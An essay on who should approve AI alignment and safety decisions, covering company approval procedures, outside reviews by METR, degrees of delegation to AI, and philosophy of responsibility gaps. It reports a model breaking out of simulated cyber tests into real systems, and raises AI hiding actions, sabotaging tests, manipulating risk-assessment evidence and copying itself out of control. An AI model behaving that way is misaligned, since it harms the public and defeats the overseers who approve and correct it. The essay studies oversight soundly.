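# Accountability when AI systems approve alignment and safety decisions

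## Who approves a model's alignment today, and how much of the judgement do AI systems supply?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and of checking whether it does. Misalignment can be minor, as when a chatbot agrees with whatever its user already believes, but it could do very great harm if a system hides its actions from the people running it or secretly sabotages the tests that should catch it. Developers cannot measure alignment directly, so they collect indirect evidence: test results, records of what the model does in use, studies of its internal workings, and arguments about how much damage it could do even if its aims were bad.

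Before a company trains an advanced model further, releases it or gives it more power, its staff usually write a document arguing from that evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable. This document is a safety assessment, and companies publish them as risk reports, safety cases and system cards. An approver, whether human or AI, then has to make the acceptance decision, which is a declaration that the evidence is sufficient to go ahead.

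So far, people have made the decision to approve a model's alignment, but AI systems already do much of the work that leads up to it. As these systems improve, it gets harder to say why they should not make the decision themselves. One obvious reason is that they would make it badly. The accountability argument is a separate reason, and it is meant to hold even if they would make it well. On this argument, the decision endangers the public, so it must stay with people whom others can hold responsible, who answer to the public and who stand to lose something if they get it wrong. Testing the argument on its own means assuming that the AI judge is at least as accurate as the best panel of human experts. Even if such a judge is right about 99 models in 100, it is wrong about one, and people will want to know who is accountable for that error.

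### Responsible in which sense?

Someone who insists that a human must "be responsible" for an approval may have any of several things in mind, and they come apart.

An agent is morally responsible for an act or its outcome if others can fittingly praise or blame the agent for it. A drunk driver, unlike the car, is morally responsible for a crash. Answerability is the duty and the ability to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask. A surgeon is answerable to a patient's family even when an operation goes wrong through nobody's fault.

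In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a report nobody is in a position to question has only informed the public. A committee that questions an executive closely but does nothing with its findings meets more of the definition, but the executive has no consequences to fear. Bovens counted informal consequences such as bad publicity as well as formal ones like dismissal, so a forum does not need the power to fine anyone. In this setting, a sanction is a consequence of a bad decision that the decision-maker has reason to avoid. Bovens also distinguished accountability from control. A forum judges past conduct, while a body that can forbid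 an act beforehand exercises control, whether or not anyone has to explain themselves to it.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, which is separate from making it well. A chief executive might explain a release with complete candour to directors who can dismiss him, and so be fully accountable to them, even though the people exposed to the risk never gave him authority to accept it for them. An engineer who hides a flaw is blameworthy even if no forum ever calls on her to explain it. An AI system could explain its verdict clearly and honestly, which looks much like answerability, but it is not at all clear that the system could meaningfully be blamed or sanctioned.

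### How a company decides

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its approval procedure in some detail. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy is voluntary and commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that depend on it. Anthropic therefore has, in effect, two responsible officers, meaning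 named people with formal authority to accept or reject a safety assessment.

Once a decision is made, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly receive it, along with the report and the internal criticism. The Trust is a group of trustees who hold no shares in the company and elect most of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve a decision in advance only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the claim that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. In Bovens's terms, the board is normally a forum for these decisions, but it becomes a controller when its advance approval is required.

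The same policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the standard, a large role in deciding what it means. The officer interprets the policy where it is unclear and proposes changes to it jointly with the chief executive, subject to board approval. The officer also receives reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy. As partial checks on this role, at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one of its recipients must sit on the board.

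The determination involves value judgements as well as factual findings, which matters for any plan to hand it to an AI system. A Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits of the models justify their risks, and even a perfect measurement of the risks would not settle how much risk is worth bearing, or for whose benefit. The factual findings are also less clear-cut than the word "threshold" suggests. When Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

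OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make these decisions internally, but they divide the work differently. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, leaves the verdict on a safety case to a corporate governance body and names no individual officer, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell who made the decision. None of the three procedures formally includes an AI system among the approvers.

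For now, the company that profits from approving a model also decides whether to approve it. In the part of its policy that addresses the whole industry, Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Its chief executive has since outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

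### What an outside reviewer can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closest to acting as an outside forum. Its first full test in that role was Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

METR reviewed that section with access to some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how badly people calibrate their answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising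 the results. The argument covered only full automation of research, although a model that greatly speeds up research without automating all of it could also be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An approver who accepts a model declares that the evidence is sufficient, and by METR's account that declaration was mistaken, even though the model was safe in this respect. Because the company's conclusion was correct, a forum would have to review the reasoning as well as the outcome to find that the approver had been lucky.

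METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and prepared a second review that accounted for the anticipated changes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated text, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Opus 4.6 had been on the market throughout the process.

The reviews of the next Risk Report, from August 2026, show how much the reviewer's position depended on terms that Anthropic set. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used only the internal version of the report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could veto publication or strike out any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk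 Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed and how far its conclusions depended on them, which is some help, but readers can't check an argument without seeing its best evidence.

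Five days after those two documents came out, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold in its safety policy at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that the system card for the company's newest model, dated one day earlier, put that model below the same threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company based the first on what it expected of future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The order of events does not show that METR's review influenced anyone.

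Under the policy, an outside reviewer has little formal power. It judges whether the report has enough information and sound reasoning, says where it disagrees, recommends ways to lower the risk, comments on the redactions, and then publishes its review. It cannot vote on the acceptance decision or delay it. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report meets two conditions: it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The company's officers, board and trust decide whether those conditions hold. The trust may also ask for a review on its own initiative, but it had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

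The terms have since improved somewhat. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, saying it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now work inside the company, which can no longer veto what they publish but can still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings.

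A month earlier, when Anthropic first promised this kind of access, Gyges (2026) had answered the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. He argues that METR has too few people, that its staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The last point seems right, and it is the one that bears on accountability. Measured against Bovens's account, METR can question and judge, but consequences have to come from others who read its findings, such as the directors, the staff, customers or a government. That makes METR a weak forum, but its findings still carry some weight, because it twice put on record that the company's evidence fell short, and a chief executive who ignored such a finding before a disaster would have a hard time explaining it afterwards. Anthropic does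 not treat outside evaluators as taking over its responsibility. It wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility", which assigns responsibility to the company but does not specify which person would answer for a bad approval.

### Four degrees of delegation

An AI system can enter this process at different depths. Four degrees are worth telling apart:

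1. **AI gathers evidence.** It runs tests or searches records, and people judge what the results amount to.
2. **AI recommends.** It offers a verdict on the evidence, and a person who is able to check that verdict decides.
3. **A human signs what they cannot check.** The signature is still necessary, but the person has no independent grounds for giving or withholding it.
4. **AI decides.** Its verdict takes effect without any human signature.

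AI systems already routinely gather evidence for alignment judgements, on a scale that people could hardly manage without them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic investigated cases where Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. AI agents searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. They missed a batch of relevant transcripts containing a fourth, which the company noticed in August while assembling material to send to METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, in which a filter checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

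A person reading one transcript a minute would need around 77 working years to read all the flagged ones. The human judgement in such an assessment therefore depends on a selection that no human made, and if it leaves something out, nobody who relies on it will know to ask. The first search did leave something out, which came to light because an outside body was due to receive the files.

AI also attacks the safeguards that the assessment relies on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways past the filters meant to stop users from getting help with biological weapons. The company's goal was for this system to match or beat its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding such holes, and in October 2026 it said it had met that goal.

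Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also contains an example of recommendation by AI. Near the end of its chapter on misalignment is a section of about two pages headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", and the company has put similar sections in its system cards. A Claude model thus comments on an argument about the safety of Claude models, which raises doubts about accuracy. Even if the review is fair and competent, it has no formal weight. The approval procedure mentions expert drafters, internal criticism and outside comments, and the chief executive and the officer may accept or disregard what a model adds to these. But if these two busy people came to treat the review as the most reliable summary of the material they are given, it could determine their decision without any change in the rules.

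Examples of AI making decisions come from research, below the level of the decision to accept a model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system in which AI agents invent and test ways to correct misbehaviour in other models. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, works on one of ten known failures, such as deception or flattery of the user. It reads the literature, proposes a training method and writes a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trains a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. Five agents work on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

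No person passes judgement on the individual methods. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves it only if the method uses no test data and borrows no training data from stronger models. A separate evaluator refuses to score anything the monitor has not approved. The score then comes from a set of three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring. For each benchmark *b* the evaluator computes how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

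closed(*b*) = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Each benchmark measures the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes, so moving a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, compared with 0.53 under an ordinary average. Methods that noticeably damage the model's general abilities are excluded whatever their score. Further tests, which the agents never see, check whether an improvement carries over to new situations.

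The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best automated method outscored the best human idea on all seven. The comparison somewhat favours the automated methods, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas after a first result and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

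For Chen and colleagues, the set-up is attractive because an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. A benchmark does decide each case, but people chose and validated the benchmarks, and a language model does the grading for some of them. Human judgement now goes into the benchmarks instead of the results, and it matters just as much there, because when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The stakes are also very different from those of a release. A bad method wastes half an hour of computing on a small research model, and the next run can correct it. The claim that a fix raises the score is also much narrower than the claim that a model is safe enough to release, for which no agreed benchmark exists.

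Bowkis and co-authors addressed that gap in May 2026 in a critique of staged handover, in which AI systems take over more and more of alignment research as developers come to trust them. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Bowkis and co-authors worry that on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement lets an automated researcher's errors pass undetected. If so, a person could approve every step of a handover, but at some point those approvals would stop testing anything, possibly without anyone announcing the change.

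A human signing what they cannot check is the hardest of the four degrees to detect from outside, because on paper it looks the same as a human acting on a recommendation. The difference is whether the signer could have found their own reason to refuse. That is harder when the report is long. The August Risk Report ran to 186 pages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), and Anthropic's policy sets no minimum time for the two officers to read such a report and no test of whether they understood it. Even a long report may leave things out. Amodei conceded in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

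The deeper problem is that the people who approve a risk assessment may depend on AI systems for its content. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The company recommends very high standards of proof for that situation. But even if the systems are honest and accurate, an officer who reads an AI-written analysis of AI-selected evidence, with an AI-written review attached, has no evidence or analysis of her own to compare it with. It is hard to tell from the published procedure whether the two people who sign at Anthropic are in that position today, though they do have human experts who draft and colleagues who object.

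### One approval, with and without a signature

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a new model and uses a second AI system to review its safety assessment. The reviewing model has a better record than any human panel. It checks the assessment and all the data behind it, and approves. The responsible officer then receives the 200-page assessment, and the company wants an answer within four hours. That gives her 72 seconds a page and no time to examine the data. She reads the summary, checks a few places that worry her, finds no mistake and countersigns. Some months later, the new model causes great harm in a way that the assessment had considered and ruled out. The reviewing model had weighed that possibility as carefully as anyone could have, but had made one of its rare errors.

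In a second version, the company has abolished the countersignature, so the release goes ahead once the reviewing model approves. The evidence, the verdict and the harm are the same as before.

In the first version, an inquiry can call the officer, and she can explain why she signed, though on the fatal route she can offer little beyond what she learned from the assessment and the reviewing model. In the second version, an AI system made the acceptance decision, and the inquiry can trace it back to the delegators, the people who chose to let the system decide. They may never have seen this assessment. The delegators may be the right people to blame, or the officer may be, or the harm may leave a responsibility gap, in which someone should be held responsible but nobody is a suitable candidate.

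## Why should the approver be someone who can be held responsible?

A short version of the accountability argument existed long before any AI system could review a safety assessment. A page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training course reads "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, found that someone apparently first posted a photograph of the page on Twitter in February 2017, that a flood destroyed the original in 2019, and that IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy. The date seems to come from one person's account, although Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, identifies the source as a 1979 training manual.

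The slogan skips a step. Nobody can hold a thermostat or a coin accountable either, and people let them settle things all the time. Ruling out an AI approver takes some reason why this kind of decision needs an accountable person behind it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Accepting a model exposes other people to a risk of serious harm.
2. Whoever exposes others to such a risk owes them someone who answers for the decision.
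3. To answer for a decision, an agent must be able to give its own reasons, be bound by a duty to the people affected, and bear consequences if the decision was bad.
4. AI systems lack at least one of these.
5. So an AI system should not be the approver.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since companies write safety assessments because of that risk. The third requires more than a fluent explanation. An officer who accepted a model can report the considerations that moved her, even if her memory is imperfect, whereas an AI system might produce an excellent justification that has little to do with how it reached its verdict. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same standard as Bovens to AI and thinks too much of today's AI fails every part of it. A model that will discuss its verdict at any length arguably meets the demand for an explanation, so the argument depends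 mostly on the sanction. Whether an AI system could ever bear a sanction depends on what such systems are, but the second premise can be tested without settling that question.

The step from the fourth line to the fifth also relies on an unstated assumption that whoever answers for a decision must have made it. A hospital director answers for a surgeon's mistakes without having performed the operation. If that kind of answering is enough, an AI system could approve the model and a person could answer for it.

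### Why does it matter that someone answers?

The philosophers Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) list four reasons for wanting to know who is responsible for a bad decision. People may need to punish someone, prevent the next error, compensate the victims, or explain to them what happened. Making an AI judge more accurate weakens some of these reasons much more than others.

On one view, the people a decision endangers are owed an explanation, whether or not it improves anything. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar claim in a 2007 paper against autonomous weapons. He argued that even an enemy's life is worth enough that someone should accept responsibility for taking it, and that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin.

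Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make the idea more exact with what they call strict moral answerability, a duty to give reasons to particular people. The duty holds regardless of fault, because the person who owes the explanation had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The officer who countersigned the fatal release after four hours may have done nothing blameworthy, but on this account she owes the injured an explanation because she could have refused or asked for another week.

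People harmed by a decision have the same right to ask what happened however accurate the approver is. A patient injured by the best surgeon in the country has as much right to ask as a patient injured by the worst. If an AI approver makes half as many errors, fewer people will have a complaint, but those who do will still have that right.

It is less clear that the complaint is against the approver. Baum and colleagues discuss people who let AI agents act for them, such as the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't check each one, so she sets rules beforehand, inspects the results later and answers for what the agent did. By the same reasoning, directors who install an AI approver had their chance to take precautions and would have to explain the decision. They could explain how they tested the approver and why they trusted it, but they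 could not say, from their own judgement, why the particular model it approved was safe enough.

The argument against AI approvers requires that people at risk be owed reasons for the particular acceptance, which is a much stronger claim than that somebody must answer for it. The stronger claim has some merit. An injured person who is told "We had good grounds to trust the system" still doesn't know why anyone ruled out the danger that injured them. Responsibility also weakens as more people share it. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, said that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability", and it is harder to hold a board responsible for a procedure it approved two years ago than an officer who signed last week. But an officer who cannot check what she signs has no better reasons to offer than the board does, so the claim to reasons favours a human approver only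 if the human really judges the evidence.

An approver who may lose her job over a bad decision has a reason to read the assessment closely. We would need experiments to measure how much this helps. But if we assume that the AI judge makes fewer errors than she does, even without fear of sanctions, the size of the effect hardly matters. Her error rate already reflects any extra care she takes, so counting the incentive as a separate advantage would count it twice.

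The prospect of being held responsible still affects people other than the approver. An engineer who expects an inquiry into who left out an awkward test result has reason to include it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds a commercial argument. Hospitals answer to patients, banks to regulators and ministries to parliaments, so a laboratory should sell faster if it can show them who checked a system, who could have refused it and who is responsible for the outcome. By the paper's own account, this works only if buyers, insurers and owners ask those questions and act on the answers. The argument also doesn't obviously require the checker to be human.

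The need to correct mistakes also remains a reason to want an approver who can be held responsible, but that responsibility can make correction harder. After a wrong approval, someone has to notice the error, admit it and withdraw the model. An officer who fears for her job has a motive to look for mistakes before she signs, but afterwards she has a motive to defend the approval. An AI approver with no career to protect might concede the error at once. A forum that can see the evidence and force a reversal probably does more for correction than the approver's own fear, and it could oversee an AI approver as well.

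When a bad decision injures people, they resent it and expect remorse and an apology from whoever made it. Philosophers call responses like resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the dispute about responsibility gaps to an older disagreement over how much these attitudes matter.

The need for someone who can fittingly be blamed is a weak reason to require a human approver. Blame is fitting only where there was fault, and a conscientious officer who makes an unlucky mistake is not at fault. Appointing a human therefore guarantees a fitting target only when the human was careless, and it would be perverse to choose an approver because she can be careless.

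Apology is different, because people do apologise for harm they caused through no fault of their own, and it means something to those who were hurt. But the apology might come from someone other than the approver. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply through a speech act, somewhat as saying "I promise" creates an obligation. If they can, a chief executive could do it for an AI approver's mistake. A more accurate approver would also make fewer mistakes that call for an apology.

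### What would be bad about a gap?

Suppose an AI approver errs, everyone involved took proper care, and nobody is to blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks what is supposed to be so terrible about that. He uses "responsibility" to mean just blame or praise, and he counts a case as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible.

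Königs argues that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was negligent, reckless or malicious, because a system's autonomy excuses none of these. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee what might go wrong. She can neither control nor predict its movements, but she is plainly to blame if it injures bystanders.

This largely answers the worry that people will stop being careful if they can't justly be blamed, made to pay or punished. Anyone who stops being careful can justly be held responsible in all three ways. A company that installs an AI approver without testing it is in the same position as the engineer. The gap protects only a company that did everything it should have, and such a company has no bad conduct to deter.

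Königs then argues against Sparrow's claim about respect. He thinks anyone choosing between sending a message of respect and saving a single life should save the life. He adds that people can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or observing a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require using the autonomous weapon. Finally, he argues that a death with nobody responsible is an insult only by convention, and that people can change a convention that gets in the way of something more important. He thinks these arguments also apply outside war.

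Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that the position is incoherent because a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. But a definition can't show whether anyone is worse off because of the situation it names. Königs had already noted that, if Champagne's definition were right, he would simply say that there are no responsibility gaps.

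Champagne's other, more substantial reply is that nobody can link a truly autonomous machine's harmful act to anything its maker did, so a charge of negligence will never succeed. He concludes that pressure has to come before release, and that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences in advance. He overstates how little a company can foresee. A company that has tested an AI approver on thousands of past cases can estimate how often it will be wrong, even if it can't tell which approvals will be wrong. But he is right that it matters whether anyone can prove carelessness. Königs himself concedes that it is hard to say how much care is enough with new technology. There is hardly any settled standard for accepting advanced models, and an inquiry into whether a company was careless will need someone who can say which doubts came up and why the company set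 them aside.

Königs defines responsibility by blame, which limits what his argument covers. Strict moral answerability holds without any fault, so somebody may owe an explanation even when nobody is to blame. His only argument against that claim is the one about respect, which treats answering as a gesture. But an explanation, unlike a monument, gives injured people something they can check, dispute and use to demand a remedy. His comparison with a saved life is harder to answer. If getting an explanation from the approver meant a substantial number of deaths, it is difficult to believe that the people at risk would want one.

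### Could a gap be welcome?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and every option leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who both need it can save only one. Even if she chooses well, she has failed the other patient, and she will probably feel that failure for years.

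Danaher sees three ways of coping with a choice that has no clean solution. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which is comfortable but false. They can make the choice and carry the guilt, which is honest, though others may then punish them unfairly. Or they can hand the choice to someone else, who suffers in their place, as Facebook's content moderators do when they look at horrific material so that others don't have to. Danaher assumes that a machine does not suffer, so delegating to one removes the burden instead of moving it, but only if people don't then trace the responsibility back to whoever delegated.

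He limits this to tragic choices where people have good reason to think the system is reliable and able to engage with the moral trade-offs. He wants open deliberation before anyone delegates, and he suggests that social insurance could compensate people for any unexpected harm that results.

Mainz and colleagues drop the restriction to tragic choices. They imagine a government that must decide who qualifies for financial aid, using either officials or an AI system that is equally accurate and makes the same kinds of errors. Either way, some people wrongly go without aid. If officials decide, some of them have also done wrong, and Mainz and colleagues argue that this is bad for those officials even if nobody ever finds out. As support, they describe a parent who learns that her daughter has been in a fight and that one of the two girls wrongfully attacked the other. The parent hopes her daughter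 wasn't the attacker, and would hope so even if the truth could never come out. If it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, there is some reason to prefer the AI system, though they acknowledge that other considerations may well outweigh it.

An acceptance decision is partly tragic in Danaher's sense, because a company that releases a model may endanger some people, and one that holds it back may deny others a treatment that the model would have helped to find. But whether a model is hiding its actions is a question of fact. Danaher borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams the point that conflicts of belief leave no regret once someone has checked the facts. A man who can't remember whether his wedding was on a Friday or a Saturday can look at a calendar, and he then has no reason to regret giving up the mistaken belief. So the case for welcoming a responsibility gap applies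 to weighing benefits against risks, but not to judging whether the model is aligned.

The doctor is a poor model even for the weighing. She did not create the shortage of ventilators, while the company built the dangerous system and stands to profit from it. The officer took the job voluntarily and probably for a high salary. The benefit of sparing the officer some guilt is small compared with the interests of everyone the officer might endanger.

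A company would also have an obvious motive to call its choices tragic. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's moral responsibility by using a technology in a decision and letting it keep others from demanding an account. Danaher answers that nobody ought to bear responsibility for the outcome in a truly tragic case, so there is nothing of comparable value to launder. He agrees that people could abuse the label "tragic", which is one reason he wants the question debated openly beforehand. That debate needs people who can explain why they delegated, so even on his view the responsibility gap would not be complete.

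### What does a less accurate judge cost?

If the AI judge is more accurate than a human, keeping the human as approver means approving some dangerous models that the AI would have caught. If people die as a result, their families will be able to question the officer who approved the model, but those who died might have preferred the more accurate judge.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects disaster if AI systems greatly speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans", unless little safety work is needed or developers hold back considerably. He is writing about research, which takes far more labour than signing off on a decision. He adds that people could evaluate automated work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, so human involvement need not delay everything.

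In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues against the IBM slogan. He says that social punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and that many people keep behaving terribly after others punish them. Engineers, he says, can record everything a computer does, take it out of service and rewrite it, which would be monstrous to do to a person. He is right that this prevents repeated errors, but in Bovens's terms it is control over the machine rather than accountability. The engineers still have to decide that a verdict was bad and that the machine needs changing, and being able to change the machine doesn't make them answerable if they fail to do so.

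The best reply to the objection about lives is that an error does its full damage only if nobody corrects it. An accountable process might make more mistakes and catch more of them. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Of 100 unsafe models, human approvers wrongly approve 4 and an AI approver wrongly approves 2. The accountable human process reverses 60% of its wrong approvals in time to prevent the harm, and the unaccountable AI process reverses 20%. For either process,

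uncorrected errors = wrong approvals × (1 − share reversed in time)

This gives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for the humans and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the AI system, so the two processes do equally well, though small changes in the assumptions break the tie.

| Assumption | Uncorrected errors, human approvers | Uncorrected errors, AI approver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The AI approver makes 1 wrong approval | 1.6 | 0.8 |
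| The AI approver makes 3 wrong approvals | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| The human process reverses only 20% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| People also reverse 60% of the AI approver's errors | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Half of all errors do their harm before anyone can act | 2.8 | 1.8 |

At the starting rates of reversal, the AI approver does better only if it makes fewer than half as many wrong approvals as the humans (0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5). If the human process is accountable only on paper and catches no larger a share of its wrong approvals than the AI process does, the AI approver does better with any lead in accuracy.

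The argument for a human approver is hardest to defend if people reverse an AI approver's errors just as often as a human's. Using the AI would then combine the better judge with the better rate of correction. This could happen if correction depends on a vigilant forum rather than on an approver with something to lose. Defenders of human approvers therefore have to show that correction depends on who approved the decision. It might, for example because only someone who had worked through the evidence would recognise the first signs of trouble.

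The last row, where all the harm comes at once, matters because people fear this kind of harm from advanced AI. A company can still withdraw a chatbot that flatters its users after it has been in use for a month, but if a model copies itself out of the company's control, correction may be impossible. The figures in that row are 4 and 2, so the process with fewer initial errors is better. The ability to correct errors therefore helps least in the catastrophes that make the acceptance decision so serious.

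The sum counts all errors as equally bad, although one undetected model that sabotages could do more harm than any number that flatter. It leaves out safe models that an approver wrongly rejects, and any good they would have done. It also assumes that errors are independent. Ten human panels will probably miss somewhat different flaws, whereas copies of one AI approver may all miss the same flaw in every model that has it. Averages don't show this difference.

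It also assigns no value to answering for a decision in itself, which is the only reason to prefer a human approver that still holds when the AI is more accurate. Someone who thinks that people at risk have a claim to the approver's own reasons can accept every number in the table and still prefer the human. If the AI approver makes 1.5 wrong approvals, it leaves 1.2 uncorrected errors and the humans leave 1.6, so keeping the humans means one more uncorrected error for every 250 unsafe models. That may be acceptable if the typical error means a few weeks of bad advice before a recall, but it is much harder to defend if the typical error kills thousands of people.

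## Does an AI approver leave a responsibility gap?

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which argued that machines that learn break the usual rule for deciding who is responsible when a machine does harm. Matthias starts from the premise that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control over what she did, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had more than one option.

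For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who had control. It lists what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, its maker is responsible. These expectations don't have to be written down. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

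A machine that goes on learning in use has no such manual. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. With a 20-minute radio delay and a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents. He then gives the vehicle a program that records pictures of the ground it has crossed and how hard each stretch was, and steers by comparing new ground with old. The vehicle falls into a hole again. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on things it had learned after landing. Again nobody is responsible, but Matthias expects learning machines to make such cases common, and in settings much more important than Mars exploration.

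Matthias's medical example is closer to an AI approver, because the machine only gives a judgement. A program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this leads to more false alarms, which cost patients money and cause them distress. Matthias thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer, who chose the less dangerous kind of error, for a false alarm when everyone knew the program's limits. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias dismisses this in a footnote because the program is meant for places without experts and would be unnecessary if an expert were always available.

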